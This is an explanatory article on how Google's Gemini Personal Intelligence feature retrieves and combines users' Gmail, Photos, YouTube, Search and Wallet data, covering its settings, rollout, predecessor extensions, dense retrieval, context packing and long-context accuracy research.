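# How Gemini Personal Intelligence reasons across Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data

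## What Personal Intelligence is and which data it can use

Personal Intelligence is an optional feature that lets Gemini, Google's AI assistant, answer questions by searching a person's Google data, including emails, photos, YouTube history and past searches. Google launched it as a beta in the United States on 14 January 2026 and has since expanded it to most of the world and to several other Google products.

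*Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced the feature with a story about buying tires. Josh Woodward, the Google vice president responsible for the Gemini app, was in line at a tire shop and needed the tire size and license plate number for a 2019 Honda minivan. Any chatbot can look up the tire size from the make, model and year, but the plate number was in his own records, not on the public web. Gemini read the seven-digit plate number from a picture in Google Photos and searched Gmail to help identify the van's trim. Woodward doesn't mention telling Gemini which app to open.

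Gemini could already fetch an email or a photo from a single app, often one the user had named (single-app retrieval). Personal Intelligence adds cross-source reasoning, in which the model itself chooses which apps to search and combines details from two or more of them to answer.

### What a model can read at one time

Gemini is built on a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it piece by piece, picking a likely continuation each time. Google trains the model on a large amount of text and images, which gives it general knowledge, such as the usual tire sizes for a Honda minivan. Google states that it does not train Gemini directly on anyone's Gmail inbox or Photos library, so a personal detail like one family's plate number has to be in the material the model reads while it answers.

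Models process text and images as units called tokens. A short English word is about one token, and a long or rare word is several. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once, and it has to fit the question, the conversation so far and any relevant emails or photos. Gemini 3, the model generation in use at launch, has a window of one million tokens, enough for several long novels. Personal archives can exceed this. A mailbox of 20,000 emails at 200 tokens each comes to four million tokens, not counting photos.

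So Gemini has to read selectively. Android Authority's launch report described a system that brings up only the most relevant items when a question needs them, instead of loading everything into the model. Selection starts with the prompt, which Gemini analyzes to determine whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with the answer, according to Google's product page, *Personal Intelligence*. They wouldn't help with a question about the boiling point of water, for example.

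A language model on its own can only write text, so when a question needs personal data, the model usually gets it through a tool call. It writes a request to another program, such as a search of the user's email for "Honda". That program runs the search, and the results go into the model's context window. The model can then write a second request based on those results. In the tire shop example, a tool call would go to Google Photos and return a picture of the van, though Woodward does not describe this step.

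### The Connected Apps

Connected Apps is Google's term for the apps that a user has allowed Gemini to read. At launch there were four groups of these apps, and past conversations with Gemini were a separate source. Connecting an app is not always enough, because each source also depends on a setting elsewhere in the user's Google account. The table follows Google's help page for the feature.

| Source | What Gemini can read | Setting that must be on |
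|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | Content in Gmail, Calendar and Drive: messages, bookings, receipts, appointments, files | Smart features in other Google products |
| Google Photos | Photos and videos, with faces, dates and places, and insights derived from them | Face Groups, with the user's own face selected; Estimate missing locations |
| YouTube | The history of what the person watched and searched for on YouTube | YouTube History |
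| Search services | Saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping, such as past searches and saved places | Web & App Activity |
| Past Gemini chats | Earlier conversations with Gemini | Keep Activity |

Workspace is probably the richest of these sources for plain facts, because so many businesses confirm bookings and purchases by email. A hotel booking in Gmail contains dates and an address, and a receipt contains the model of a product. Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026) gives the example of someone with a broken device who has forgotten which model they bought. Gemini can find the model in the receipt and give troubleshooting steps for it. Calendar adds appointments, and Drive adds documents that the person wrote or saved.

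Photos requires the most setup. The user has to turn on Face Groups, the Google Photos feature that sorts pictures by the faces in them, and mark which face is their own. They also have to let Google estimate where a picture was taken if the file has no location. Google does not explain why, but Gemini probably needs this information for requests such as photos from "my last vacation", where it has to identify the user and the pictures taken away from home. A place in one of Gemini's answers may therefore be based on Google's estimate rather than a location recorded by the camera.

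YouTube history and past searches are less conclusive evidence. A receipt shows that someone bought a router, while a week of videos about routers might mean a purchase, a school project or a fault in the router they already own. Google suggests some direct questions for this data, such as "What did I search for last month?", which a saved history can answer without interpretation. To make recommendations, however, the model has to guess the user's tastes from a list of clicks.

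Turning off Keep Activity, the setting that saves a person's conversations with Gemini, makes all of Personal Intelligence unavailable. People who don't want Google to store their chats therefore can't use the feature, even if they would happily let it read their email. The other settings have narrower effects. Turning off YouTube History, for example, removes only the YouTube part.

Google has since added a fifth app, Google Wallet, which stores cards, tickets and passes on a phone. In late September, Sood (2026) reported in *Gemini can now dig into your Google Wallet to analyze your spending* that Gemini could read boarding passes, event tickets and loyalty cards there. It could also read bank and card transactions if the user linked the accounts through Plaid, a company that connects bank accounts to other software. On 13 November, Google (2026) announced the Wallet connection for all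 Gemini app users in the US. It is optional and read-only, so Gemini can summarize spending or find a forgotten subscription but cannot move money. The user types "@Google Wallet" and then the question (Sood, 2026, *Google Wallet now lets Gemini analyze your spending*). This is closer to choosing the app than to letting Gemini choose it, and it's unclear how often Gemini uses Wallet when the user doesn't name it.

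### Turning it on and off

Personal Intelligence is off by default. During setup, a user can connect all available apps, some of them or none, and can change this at any time in the Connected Apps settings. Google's instructions list one switch each for Photos, Workspace, Search services and YouTube, but none for the individual services within Workspace, so a user who wants Gemini to read their calendar apparently has to let it read their mail too.

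Each chat also has its own switch in the Tools menu beside the text box. When it is off, Gemini answers without using past chats, the user's saved instructions or Connected Apps. The chat keeps this setting if the user returns to it, but every new chat starts with Personal Intelligence on. If the user changes the setting partway through a chat, Gemini can still use the earlier messages, including any personal details in them. The "Try without personalization" option produces a second version of a single answer without using the personal data.

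The chat switch controls whether personal data goes into a chat but doesn't change what Google keeps afterwards, so Gemini can still draw on an unpersonalized conversation when answering in another. A user who wants to prevent this needs a temporary chat, which Google does not save to the account's activity.

To stop Gemini from using a personal detail, the user has to both delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app it came from. Otherwise, Gemini may find the detail again in an old chat or in the app. Google warns that deleting the original email or photo may not affect Gemini until days later. Even after the user disconnects Search services or YouTube, Gemini can still use public information from both, such as ordinary search results.

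### Where it is available

The first users were US subscribers to Google AI Pro and AI Ultra, which cost $19.99 and $249.99 a month according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The feature worked on the web, Android and iOS with any model in Gemini's menu. Users had to be at least 18 and sign in with a personal Google account, not a business or education one.

Later in January, Google brought the feature to AI Mode, the part of Google Search that gives written answers. Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* describes it as an experiment for the same group of subscribers, available in English and limited to Gmail and Photos. On 17 March, Google dropped the subscription requirement in the US. Free users got the feature in AI Mode that day, and it began rolling out to them in the Gemini app and in Gemini in Chrome, the assistant built into Google's browser.

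Google brought Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app to other countries in April. Arab News reported the Arab region launch on 14 April in *Google launches Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app across Arab region* (2026). The release covered subscribers to AI Pro, AI Ultra and the cheaper AI Plus, in every language that Gemini supports. It excluded the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK, according to Thurrott's *Google Delivers Personal Intelligence in Gemini (Mostly) Worldwide*. Google promised free users outside the US access within weeks. In May it extended the AI Mode version to nearly 200 countries and territories and 98 languages, with no subscription required, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026).

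Meanwhile, Google was connecting Personal Intelligence to more of its products. Subscribers had been able to create images based on their own data since April, according to The Next Web's *Google makes Gemini's personalized image generation free for all US users*. Sharon (2026) announced the free version for eligible people in the US on 29 June, in *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users*. In October, Google brought Personal Intelligence to Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's dashboard screen. Priyadarshini (2026), in *Google is making Gemini smarter behind the wheel*, lists flight updates, directions to appointments and restaurant suggestions among its uses.

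By July, Google's product page described a beta for eligible users everywhere except the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria. Users still had to be adults with personal accounts, but the page no longer mentioned a paid plan. The page doesn't explain the four exclusions, and Google may have changed the list since.

It is unclear whether Personal Intelligence works in Search in Nigeria. The May expansion of AI Mode appeared to include the country, but TechCabal's *Everything announced at the Google I/O 2026* (2026) reported that Google's own subscription page still described Personal Intelligence as a US-only feature. TechCabal advised Nigerian readers to treat it as announced but not confirmed. The July exclusion does not settle the question because it applies to the Gemini app.

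Within the US, the Photos connection was not available in Texas or Illinois because of state privacy laws, Washenko (2026) reported in June in *Google expands personalized intelligence to Gemini app image creation*. A driver in Houston could have connected Gmail to find the van's trim, but Gemini could not have retrieved the plate number from Photos.

The data Gemini can read also depends on where the person asks. AI Mode started with fewer sources than the Gemini app and has been catching up. On 23 November, Stein announced in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours* (2026) that AI Mode would connect to Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app. Wallet came first, joining Gmail, Calendar and Photos (Newsroom America, *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers*, 2026), and Google promised the other two in the following weeks. Until the Drive connection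 arrives, someone with a lease saved there as a PDF can ask the Gemini app when the lease ends, but AI Mode can't read the file.

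## How this differs from the earlier Gemini extensions

An answer involves cross-source reasoning only if it draws on several apps and the model chose them. A request to find a resume in Drive and summarize it is single-app retrieval, because all the material comes from one file.

Many requests involve several apps or let Gemini choose the source, but not both. If a user tells Gemini to find a date in Gmail and add it to Calendar, the request involves two apps, but the user chose them. If Gemini decides on its own to check only the user's search history, the model made the choice but used one source. Google released features of both kinds between 2023 and 2025, so Personal Intelligence differed less from earlier features than its launch suggested.

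### From Bard Extensions to Personal Intelligence

Google first connected its chatbot, then called Bard, to personal data on 19 September 2023. *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* (Pinsky, 2023) introduced Bard Extensions, which linked the chatbot to Gmail, Docs, Drive, Maps, YouTube and Google's flight and hotel searches. In Pinsky's main example, a user planning a trip to the Grand Canyon could ask Bard to find dates in Gmail that suited everyone, look up flights and hotels, get directions to the airport and show videos of things to do at the canyon, all in one conversation. According to 9to5Google's *Bard Extensions let Google access your Gmail and Docs*, Bard could use details from an email in the flight and hotel lookups, so the user didn't have to retype them.

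Bard could access the user's own material only through the Gmail, Docs and Drive extensions. The other extensions were closer to ordinary search engines. For instance, Bard could give driving directions from Maps, but not routes to the last five restaurants the user had visited, according to Popular Science's *How to use Bard AI for Gmail, YouTube, Google Flights, and more*. In that hands-on test, Bard sometimes read the wrong emails or missed relevant ones, but it could also answer questions that a normal Gmail search can't, such as which of yesterday's emails was the most cheerful.

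Users could direct a question to a particular extension by typing @ and its name, as in "@Gmail". These @-mentions still work in Gemini.

Google took the next step in May 2024, when it announced Ask Photos, a Google Photos feature that answers questions about a person's photo library. One of Google's sample questions was what themes a family had chosen for their daughter Lena's birthday parties. The photos may not have captions that give the answer, so the system has to work it out from the decorations and cakes.

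*Google Research at Google I/O 2024* (Matias and Manyika, 2024) describes how two Gemini models share the work in Ask Photos. An agent model works out what the user wants, picks a search tool and writes a search, which can cover dates and places and also match a description such as "a person smiling while riding a bike". An answer model then studies the photos found, together with their dates and locations, and writes a reply. This goes well beyond fetching an item, since the birthday question may require comparing pictures from several years. But Ask Photos worked within a single app, so it couldn't connect a photo of the cake with the email in which someone ordered it.

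In January 2025, Google let all Gemini users use several extensions in a single prompt. For example, someone could ask for high-protein lunch ideas and have Gemini save them to a Google Keep note. Google then renamed extensions "apps", which did not by itself change what they could do. Android Authority's *Google just made Gemini Extensions more approachable with a simple rebrand* (2025) reported on 4 March that a test version of Gemini used the new name, and Google (2025) used it in its own announcements, adding "formerly known as 'extensions'".

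The Photos connection followed in April 2025, at first for a small group of invited users. Li (2025) reported in *How the Gemini app's new Google Photos integration will work* that people could use it by typing "@Google Photos" or including "my photos" in a prompt. They could ask for recent selfies, or for their driver's license number if they had a picture of the license.

Meanwhile, Google was working on personalization, which aims to adapt an answer to the user rather than to find an item. In February 2025, Gemini began to recall earlier conversations for paying subscribers, as Citron announced in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* (2025). On 13 March, Google added an experiment that used Search history. Users chose "Personalization (experimental)" from the model menu and gave Gemini permission to read their past searches. Gemini then analyzed each prompt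 to determine whether the history would improve the answer. In *Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps* (2025), Citron suggested asking, for example, where to go on vacation that summer.

This experiment is probably the closest ancestor of Personal Intelligence. It could draw on Search history, past chats and saved preferences, and could show which of them it had used. It fell short of cross-source reasoning only because it used data from just one app, Search. Citron promised to add Photos and YouTube in the following months.

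In August 2025, Google made Gemini use past chats automatically. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* (2025), subscribers previously had to ask Gemini to recall a conversation, but the new version picked up details and preferences unprompted and was on by default. Someone who had chatted about a favorite comic book might ask for a birthday party theme and get one based on its characters.

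### One request, before and after

Google's technical paper on the new feature, *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), uses the example of a person who asks Gemini to list restaurants near their hotel for an upcoming trip. The request doesn't specify the hotel, the city, the dates or what the person likes to eat.

This wording would probably have failed with the 2024 extensions because it doesn't mention email. On a help page from May 2024, Google told users to ask explicitly for their Gmail, Docs or Drive content in every new conversation. Without the booking, Gemini could only have asked for the hotel's name or made generic suggestions.

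A user who knew the rule could still have used two prompts, first asking Gemini to find the hotel confirmation in their email and then asking for restaurants near that address. The second prompt didn't need to mention email, because the rule applied only to the start of a conversation. Google gave the example of a parent who asks for a summary of recent emails from an elementary school and then types "When is pajama day?" The Gmail extension could not open attachments, however, so Gemini could not have found a hotel address that appeared only in an attached PDF.

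The table compares the work involved in each version. The left-hand version is reconstructed from the help page and the tests of the time, and the right-hand version follows Google's description.

| Part of the task | With the 2024 extensions | With Personal Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Find the hotel and the dates | The user asks for the booking and mentions email | Gemini searches recent emails |
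| Allow for the arrival time | The user asks for the flight email too, or types in the time | Gemini can find the flight as part of the same request |
| Find restaurants nearby | Gemini uses Google Maps automatically | No change |
| Suit the user's tastes | The user describes them, or asks for old reservations in their email | Gemini searches for past reservations and can also use photos, chats, searches and YouTube history |
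| Include places the user has saved | The user types them in | Gemini can use the saved places |

The user no longer has to work out which facts matter, which is a bigger change than not having to type two or three short prompts. People planning dinners may not think to mention that their flight lands at ten at night, which rules out most restaurants on the first evening. Venkatachary includes the arrival time among the details that Gemini should find for itself.

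This example illustrates what Google built the feature to do, but it is not a record of a real session and does not show how often Gemini finds all of these details.

### How far Google's contrast holds

Google and early press coverage contrasted the new feature with the earlier extensions in three ways, each partly true. Users previously had to say where to look, Gemini could find information but not connect it, and it had fewer sources to work with.

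@-mentions were always optional in the earlier Gemini extensions. According to Google's 2024 help page, Gemini checked which extensions could help with a prompt and used them automatically. Popular Science had earlier seen Bard do the same, going to Google Hotels when someone asked about the price of a room for the weekend. Venkatachary, however, describes the earlier features as "explicit information retrieval" and gives the example of tagging @Gmail to find flight details. Droid Life's *Google Just Gave Gemini “Personal Intelligence”* also told readers they no longer needed to be as specific.

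Personal content was the exception. When Popular Science asked about plans made with a particular contact, Bard searched Gmail only if the prompt included the words "over email". Google's contrast is therefore fair for personal content, which matters most here, although users only needed to include an ordinary word like "email", not a special command.

The rule hasn't entirely gone away. In August 2026, Google's help page for the Workspace connection still told people to mention Gmail, email or another service in every new conversation, and still used the pajama day example. Google's *Search for your photos, videos & more with Gemini Apps* recommended typing "@Google Photos" to make sure Gemini uses the app.

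These instructions may cover only the basic connections, which also serve people without Personal Intelligence. Both help pages refer readers elsewhere for personalization. Google doesn't say this explicitly, though, and naming the app may still make a search more reliable even with the new feature on. The only relevant hands-on test, Zapier's *Gemini connected apps* (2026), found that Gemini could sometimes identify the right app from context. This worked "pretty well" for Google's own apps, such as Gmail, but apps from other companies, such as the design tool Canva, needed an @-mention.

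Gemini's ability to find information "without being told where to look" therefore differs from the earlier extensions only in degree. In 2023, Gemini could already choose among public services, and in early 2025 it could decide whether to consult a user's Search history. With Personal Intelligence, it can also decide whether to consult the user's mailbox and photo library. Naming the app is still a sensible precaution when the user knows where the answer is.

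The second contrast is between finding information and connecting it. Google's help page for Personal Intelligence says the old Gemini was "great at finding info" and presents connecting that information across apps as new. Android Authority's *Gemini can now remember your life, not just answer questions* (2026) is blunter, saying Gemini could fetch an email or a photo but "didn't really think across them". This is hard to reconcile with Pinsky's 2023 promise that Bard could find information even when it was spread "across multiple apps and services".

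The examples from those years help explain the discrepancy. In the Grand Canyon example, Gmail is the only source of personal information. Gemini takes the dates from an email thread and then looks up only public information. *New Gemini app features, available to try at no cost* (Citron, 2025) describes a March 2025 example with the same structure, in which a single prompt asks Gemini to find a cookie recipe on YouTube, add the ingredients to a shopping list and locate grocery stores that are still open. The prompt involves three apps, but the user has specified every step, and each app only supplies something for the next one or stores the result.

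None of this requires Gemini to combine evidence from two personal archives. It did that in the minivan example, when it took the plate number from a photo and looked in Gmail for the trim. Google presents this way of connecting records as new, and its earlier announcements didn't include a comparable example.

The older versions may still have been capable of this. The model behind the cookie example could break a request into steps and assess its own progress, and a user with both Gmail and Photos connected could presumably have asked it to check the two together. Venkatachary credits the improvement to Gemini 3's better reasoning and tool use and to the Personal Intelligence engine, which Google built to retrieve data from several sources at once. But the paper contains no test of the new system against the old one, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

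Google tells users that Gemini now has access to data from more apps, but three of the four groups of apps available at launch had a predecessor. Access to Workspace content dates back to the 2023 extensions. Access to Search history and Photos arrived in the spring of 2025, though Search history was an experiment and few people had the Photos connection at first. The clearest addition is YouTube history, since the old YouTube extension only searched for public videos. Search services also covers saved data from Maps and Shopping, beyond the past searches used in the 2025 experiment.

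The bigger change is that these sources can all contribute to the same answer. In 2025, users had to select a special mode from the model menu for Gemini to consider their past searches, while questions about their pictures went through the Photos connection. Personal Intelligence has one setup process for all of these sources and needs no special mode.

Some improvements that a returning user might notice have little to do with Personal Intelligence. In 2024, Gemini couldn't read email attachments, spreadsheets or presentations. By August 2026, Google had removed all three from its list of the Workspace connection's limitations, though comments and images inside emails and documents were still on it. These changes apply to the basic connection, so they would help even someone who only asks Gemini to find one file.

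Two further differences are well supported, and both concern what Gemini does with the data once it has access. The first is that it infers preferences from records that don't state them. The extensions mostly handled requests for a fact or a document, such as a date in an email or the deposit in a lease. In the restaurant example, Gemini looks up old reservations to learn what kind of food the person likes, even if no email ever mentioned it. Google had begun making such inferences in 2025, when the Search experiment could base restaurant recommendations on recent searches about food. Besides what people typed, Personal Intelligence uses evidence of what they did, such as where they ate and which places they photographed.

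The other difference is that Gemini may use personal data when the question doesn't ask for it. In Venkatachary's example, a user asks what kind of socks to buy, and Gemini might recommend only running socks because the user has a marathon coming up. Google lists this as a mistake, but it also shows how the feature works, since nothing in the question mentions email or a calendar. Under the old rule, this question would not have led to a search of Gmail. The paper describes the goal as "a continuous stream of context to inform every interaction", whereas the earlier extensions looked up information, such as a flight, on request.

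Gemini had already used past chats this way since August 2025. Extending this to email and photos changes how people control their data. With the extensions, they did so largely through how they worded a question, and someone who didn't mention email could generally expect an answer that didn't use it. With Personal Intelligence, the user gives permission in advance, and Gemini decides for each question whether to use the data. People who want an impersonal answer now have to change a setting or ask for one.

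### What happened to existing connections

Many people had already connected Gmail or Photos to Gemini when Personal Intelligence launched, and Google did not move them to the new feature automatically. Woodward explained in a footnote to the launch announcement that their connections would stay on with limited features, "like basic information retrieval", until they opted in. For a while, two subscribers with the same apps connected could get quite different answers to the restaurant question if only one of them had opted in.

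Starting setup turned off the old connections, which evidently confused some people. By March 2026, Google's help page included an entry for users who wondered why Workspace and Photos were disconnected. Google explained there that the launch had reset their settings and that they could reconnect the apps with Personal Intelligence.

The entry doesn't mention a way to go back to basic retrieval alone. Someone who liked asking Gemini for a particular email, but didn't want it to use their mailbox for advice about socks, apparently had to skip the setup.

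## How Gemini finds personal details and fits them into its context

Gemini gets personal data through tool calls to the Personal Intelligence engine, which retrieves the data from the connected apps. The Gemini app and AI Mode in Search both use this engine.

In Venkatachary's January paper, Google lists tool calls, dense retrieval and context packing as the main techniques in the process, but doesn't explain how it implements them. Tool calls and dense retrieval are standard in search and AI systems, so how they generally work is well known.

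### The search loop

Suppose that in Venkatachary's restaurant example, the hotel is in Lisbon and the user arrives on 12 March. Gemini might go through these steps:

1. Gemini judges whether personal data could help. "My hotel" and "my upcoming trip" only make sense in relation to the user's own records, so this is an easy case. A question about which socks to buy is harder, because Gemini could answer it adequately without personal data.
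2. It writes the first searches. One looks for the trip in recent emails. Another can look for past restaurant reservations at the same time, because it doesn't depend on the destination.
3. It reads the results. The hotel confirmation contains an address in Lisbon and a check-in date.
4. It searches again using these details. It can now look for a flight to Lisbon on 12 March and for places in Lisbon that the user has saved.
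5. It looks up restaurants near the address, compares them with the personal details and writes the answer.

The two searches in step 2 come from Google's paper, and so do the four kinds of detail Gemini needs (the hotel, the arrival time, past dining and saved places). Lisbon, the date and the order of the steps are illustrative.

Gemini needs the second round because the user never mentioned Lisbon. A single search based on the original request could find emails about hotels and restaurants, but nothing in the request would make it rank a flight to Lisbon above any other flight. Gemini can repeat steps 3 and 4 until it has enough information to answer or stops finding anything useful.

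A mistake early in the loop affects everything after it. If Gemini takes the address from last year's hotel in Madrid, it will look for saved restaurants in Madrid and may well find some, so the finished list can look carefully researched. Google says on its product page that Gemini will try to point out the personal information it used, and users can ask for it if it doesn't, so a mention of the Madrid booking would reveal the mistake to the user.

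### Response time

Each round of searching makes the user wait longer. Searches that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, but the flight search can't start until Gemini has read the hotel booking. Google hasn't published timings, but if a round took two seconds, three rounds in a row would add six seconds before Gemini began to write.

Google limits the delay by treating general and personal questions differently, with general questions getting a faster response. For a personal question, the app may show a "Personalizing" or "Personal Intelligence" indicator while Gemini retrieves the user's data and reasons over it. Someone who asks about socks and sees the indicator can tell early that Gemini has classified the question as personal, and can expect an answer that takes their personal details into account.

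Users can also shorten the wait by choosing "Answer now", which is available with Thinking and Pro, the two menu options that reason for longer than Fast. Google doesn't explain what happens to searches still in progress. If Gemini answers with what it has found so far, someone who chose "Answer now" just after the hotel search might get restaurants in the right neighborhood that close before their flight lands.

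### Finding items by meaning

For each search, the engine has to pick a few items out of thousands. A keyword search looks for the words in the query, which works well for a confirmation number or a person's name but less well when the sender used different words. A search for "hotel" could miss a guesthouse's email that says only "your stay is confirmed".

Dense retrieval handles such cases by comparing meanings. A program called an embedding model converts each email or photo into a list of numbers, its embedding, and gives similar lists to items with similar meanings. It converts the query in the same way. The system then scores each item by the inner product of the two lists. To calculate this, it multiplies the first number in one list by the first number in the other, does the same for every other position and adds up the results:

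score(q, d) = q · d = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Here q is the embedding of the query, d is the embedding of an item and n is the length of each list. The search returns the k items with the highest scores, where k is a number the designers choose, such as 10.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. Suppose instead that an embedding has only three numbers, which stand roughly for travel, lodging and shopping offers. The query "hotel for my upcoming trip" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the mailbox contains three emails.

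| Email | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's hotel booking | (0.9, 0.45, 0) | 0.72 + 0.27 + 0 | 0.99 |
| Coming hotel booking | (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.72 + 0.24 + 0 | 0.96 |
| Newsletter | (0.1, 0.1, 0.99) | 0.08 + 0.06 + 0 | 0.14 |

The newsletter correctly scores far lower than either booking. But last year's booking scores slightly higher than the coming one, so a search with k = 1 would return the wrong hotel. Many systems first scale every embedding to the same length, but the order stays the same, with last year's booking scoring about 0.98 and the coming one about 0.97.

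The two bookings have almost the same meaning, and small differences in wording decide which scores higher. The user cares whether the stay is in the future, but embeddings are poorly suited to this because an email's embedding stays the same while the dates that count as "upcoming" change every day. The system therefore has to use dates as well.

The simplest way Gemini could do this is to search only recent emails, and Google's description of it looking for the trip in "recent emails" suggests it may do something similar. But that search could miss the confirmation for a trip booked ten months ahead. Filtering by check-in date would be more reliable, though a program would first have to extract that date from each confirmation. The search could also return both bookings and let the model read the dates. That adds only a few hundred tokens, but the model would then have to choose between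 two addresses.

Ask Photos could already include dates in its searches. Personal Intelligence may well do the same, but Google hasn't described how it combines dates with dense retrieval.

### Gemini Embedding

Venkatachary mentions Gemini Embeddings, Google's embedding models, as an example of the research behind the engine's retrieval. When Personal Intelligence launched, the version of these models available to developers handled only text. A text-only model can search photos only if each one has a written description. Otherwise, the system needs a separate model for images.

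On 10 March 2026, *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026) announced a successor that produces the same kind of embedding for text, images, video, audio and documents. A system can therefore compare a typed query directly with a photo. Google's page for cloud customers, also titled *Gemini Embedding 2*, gives the example of searching for an image with a text description. In the restaurant request, a search for "seafood by the harbor" could find a photo from an earlier vacation even if it had no caption.

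Google last updated the current version, Gemini Embedding 2, in April, according to its *Gemini Embedding 2 model*. It accepts up to 8,192 tokens at a time, far more than most emails need, but a long document has to be split. Developers can choose embeddings of 128 to 3,072 numbers. Longer ones can capture finer distinctions but take up more storage, which adds up quickly for a service with many millions of users. At four bytes per number, full-length embeddings for 30,000 emails and photos would take about 370 megabytes, and embeddings of 768 numbers would take about 92.

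Google has not announced whether Personal Intelligence uses Gemini Embedding 2. Switching to it would make sense because so much of the material is photos, but Google would have to re-embed every item, since embeddings from different models generally aren't comparable.

### Context packing and the size of a personal archive

Even a good search can return more than the model can process effectively. Google addresses this with context packing, which Venkatachary describes as a technique to "dynamically identify and synthesize appropriate pieces of information" for the model.

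"Identify" presumably means selecting the relevant items, while "synthesize" suggests that Google also condenses them. In the Lisbon example, Google would select the hotel and flight confirmations from thousands of emails, and might condense twenty old restaurant reservations into one line about the user's usual choices.

A rough estimate shows why Google needs this. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words, so a 200-token email has roughly 120 to 160 words. The same guide puts video at about 100 tokens per second by default. Google's *Media resolution* gives a default of 1,120 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models. The table adds photos and video to the earlier example of a 20,000-email mailbox. The amounts are invented. The rates are for developers, so the Gemini app may process images differently.

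| Material | Amount | Tokens for each | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 20,000 | 200 | 4 million |
| Photos | 10,000 | 1,120 | 11.2 million |
| Video | 100 minutes | 100 per second | 0.6 million |
| Whole archive | | | 15.8 million |

This total is about 15 times the size of a one-million-token window, and it excludes attachments, YouTube history and past searches. At the lowest image setting, 280 tokens per photo, the total falls to 7.4 million tokens, which is still about seven times the size of the window.

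Real archives can be smaller. For *According to Me*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about four years of emails, photos and videos to test personal question answering. The archive comes to 2.25 million tokens, though they counted only 300 tokens for each photo or video.

Venkatachary goes much further, stating that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed the window "by orders of magnitude". That would mean at least 100 million tokens, or about 90,000 photos at the default rate. Some people have that many, but the estimate above suggests that a more ordinary archive exceeds the window by one order of magnitude rather than several.

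Newer models haven't changed this. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026), and its window is still one million tokens, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon has a window of 1,048,576 tokens, which also has to hold the model's reasoning and its answer, whereas Gemini 3 had a separate allowance of 65,536 tokens for output. If the same amount is set aside for output, Argon has room for about 983,000 tokens of input, slightly less than Gemini 3.

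Many users have far less space than this. A Google help page about the Gemini app lists a different context size for each plan. The table shows how many emails or photos would fill each window, using the same rates as before.

| Plan | Context size | Emails alone | Photos alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 32,000 tokens | 160 | 28 |
| AI Plus | 128,000 tokens | 640 | 114 |
| AI Pro and AI Ultra | 1 million tokens | 5,000 | 892 |

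The help page predates Gemini 4 in the app, so Google may have changed these sizes. Its discussion of the context window also mainly covers uploaded files, so it's unclear whether the same limits apply to data from the Personal Intelligence engine. If they do, context packing matters most for free users. Gemini could easily fit a hotel booking, a flight and a few dozen reservations into 32,000 tokens, but it couldn't look closely at the photos from even one vacation.

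### How accuracy changes as the context grows

Google could eventually drop context packing and load everything if window size were the only obstacle. The case for doing so is strongest if models can find any detail in a long input. Google's developer guide *Long context* describes Gemini's retrieval across its one-million-token window as "near-perfect", at more than 99%.

Independent results are much less encouraging. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to one million tokens. In its retrieval test, a model must reproduce a specified passage from among eight similar ones hidden in a long conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85 out of 100 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, but only 50 across the full range up to one million. The second average includes the shorter inputs, so the average between 128,000 and one million tokens works out at about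 45.

Both claims may be accurate, because Google's figure is probably for a simpler task, such as finding one distinctive fact. But the harder test is more like searching a mailbox, which contains many hotel bookings that differ only in a name, an address and a date.

Long inputs hurt some abilities more than others. In a test of learning a task from examples in the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 across the full range of input lengths. Retrieval and question answering declined most across the models, and a personal assistant needs both to find a booking. Gemini 4 may do better, since Huang and colleagues tested the previous generation.

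Accuracy also falls at lengths well below one million tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models answering questions about documents that total 32,000 tokens and then 128,000. Accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length, although one model did not get worse. Most models also invented answers more often when asked about things the documents never mentioned. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. If Gemini behaves similarly, reading more unrelated mail might make it more likely to invent a flight number when someone asks about a flight they booked by phone and their mail doesn't mention it.

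Neither test separates the effect of the input's length from the effect of its content. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated them by hiding a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in other text and asking small open models for the code. When the other text was neutral, such as random words, one model was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When Liu filled the same space with sentences of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code, that model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

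Liu's explanation is based on attention, which gives each earlier token a weight when the model produces the next one. The weights add up to a fixed total, so sentences that resemble the correct one take weight away from it. Across five models, the weight left on the correct sentence predicted errors far better than the length of the input did. But Liu did not change the weights directly, so the experiment doesn't prove that they cause the errors.

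Nothing in the rival sentences showed which code was correct, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess, and with one rival would have been right only half the time. The models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Google's are probably far larger. The experiment is therefore better evidence that contradictions are harmful than of how often Gemini would choose the wrong hotel.

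Still, it points to a weakness in relying on dense retrieval. A search for hotel bookings filters out newsletters and family news, which might have done little harm, and keeps the emails that are easiest to confuse. Liu recommends resolving contradictions before the text reaches the model, which should help more than shortening it. For the Lisbon trip, this would mean dropping the Madrid booking, or at least marking it as last year's.

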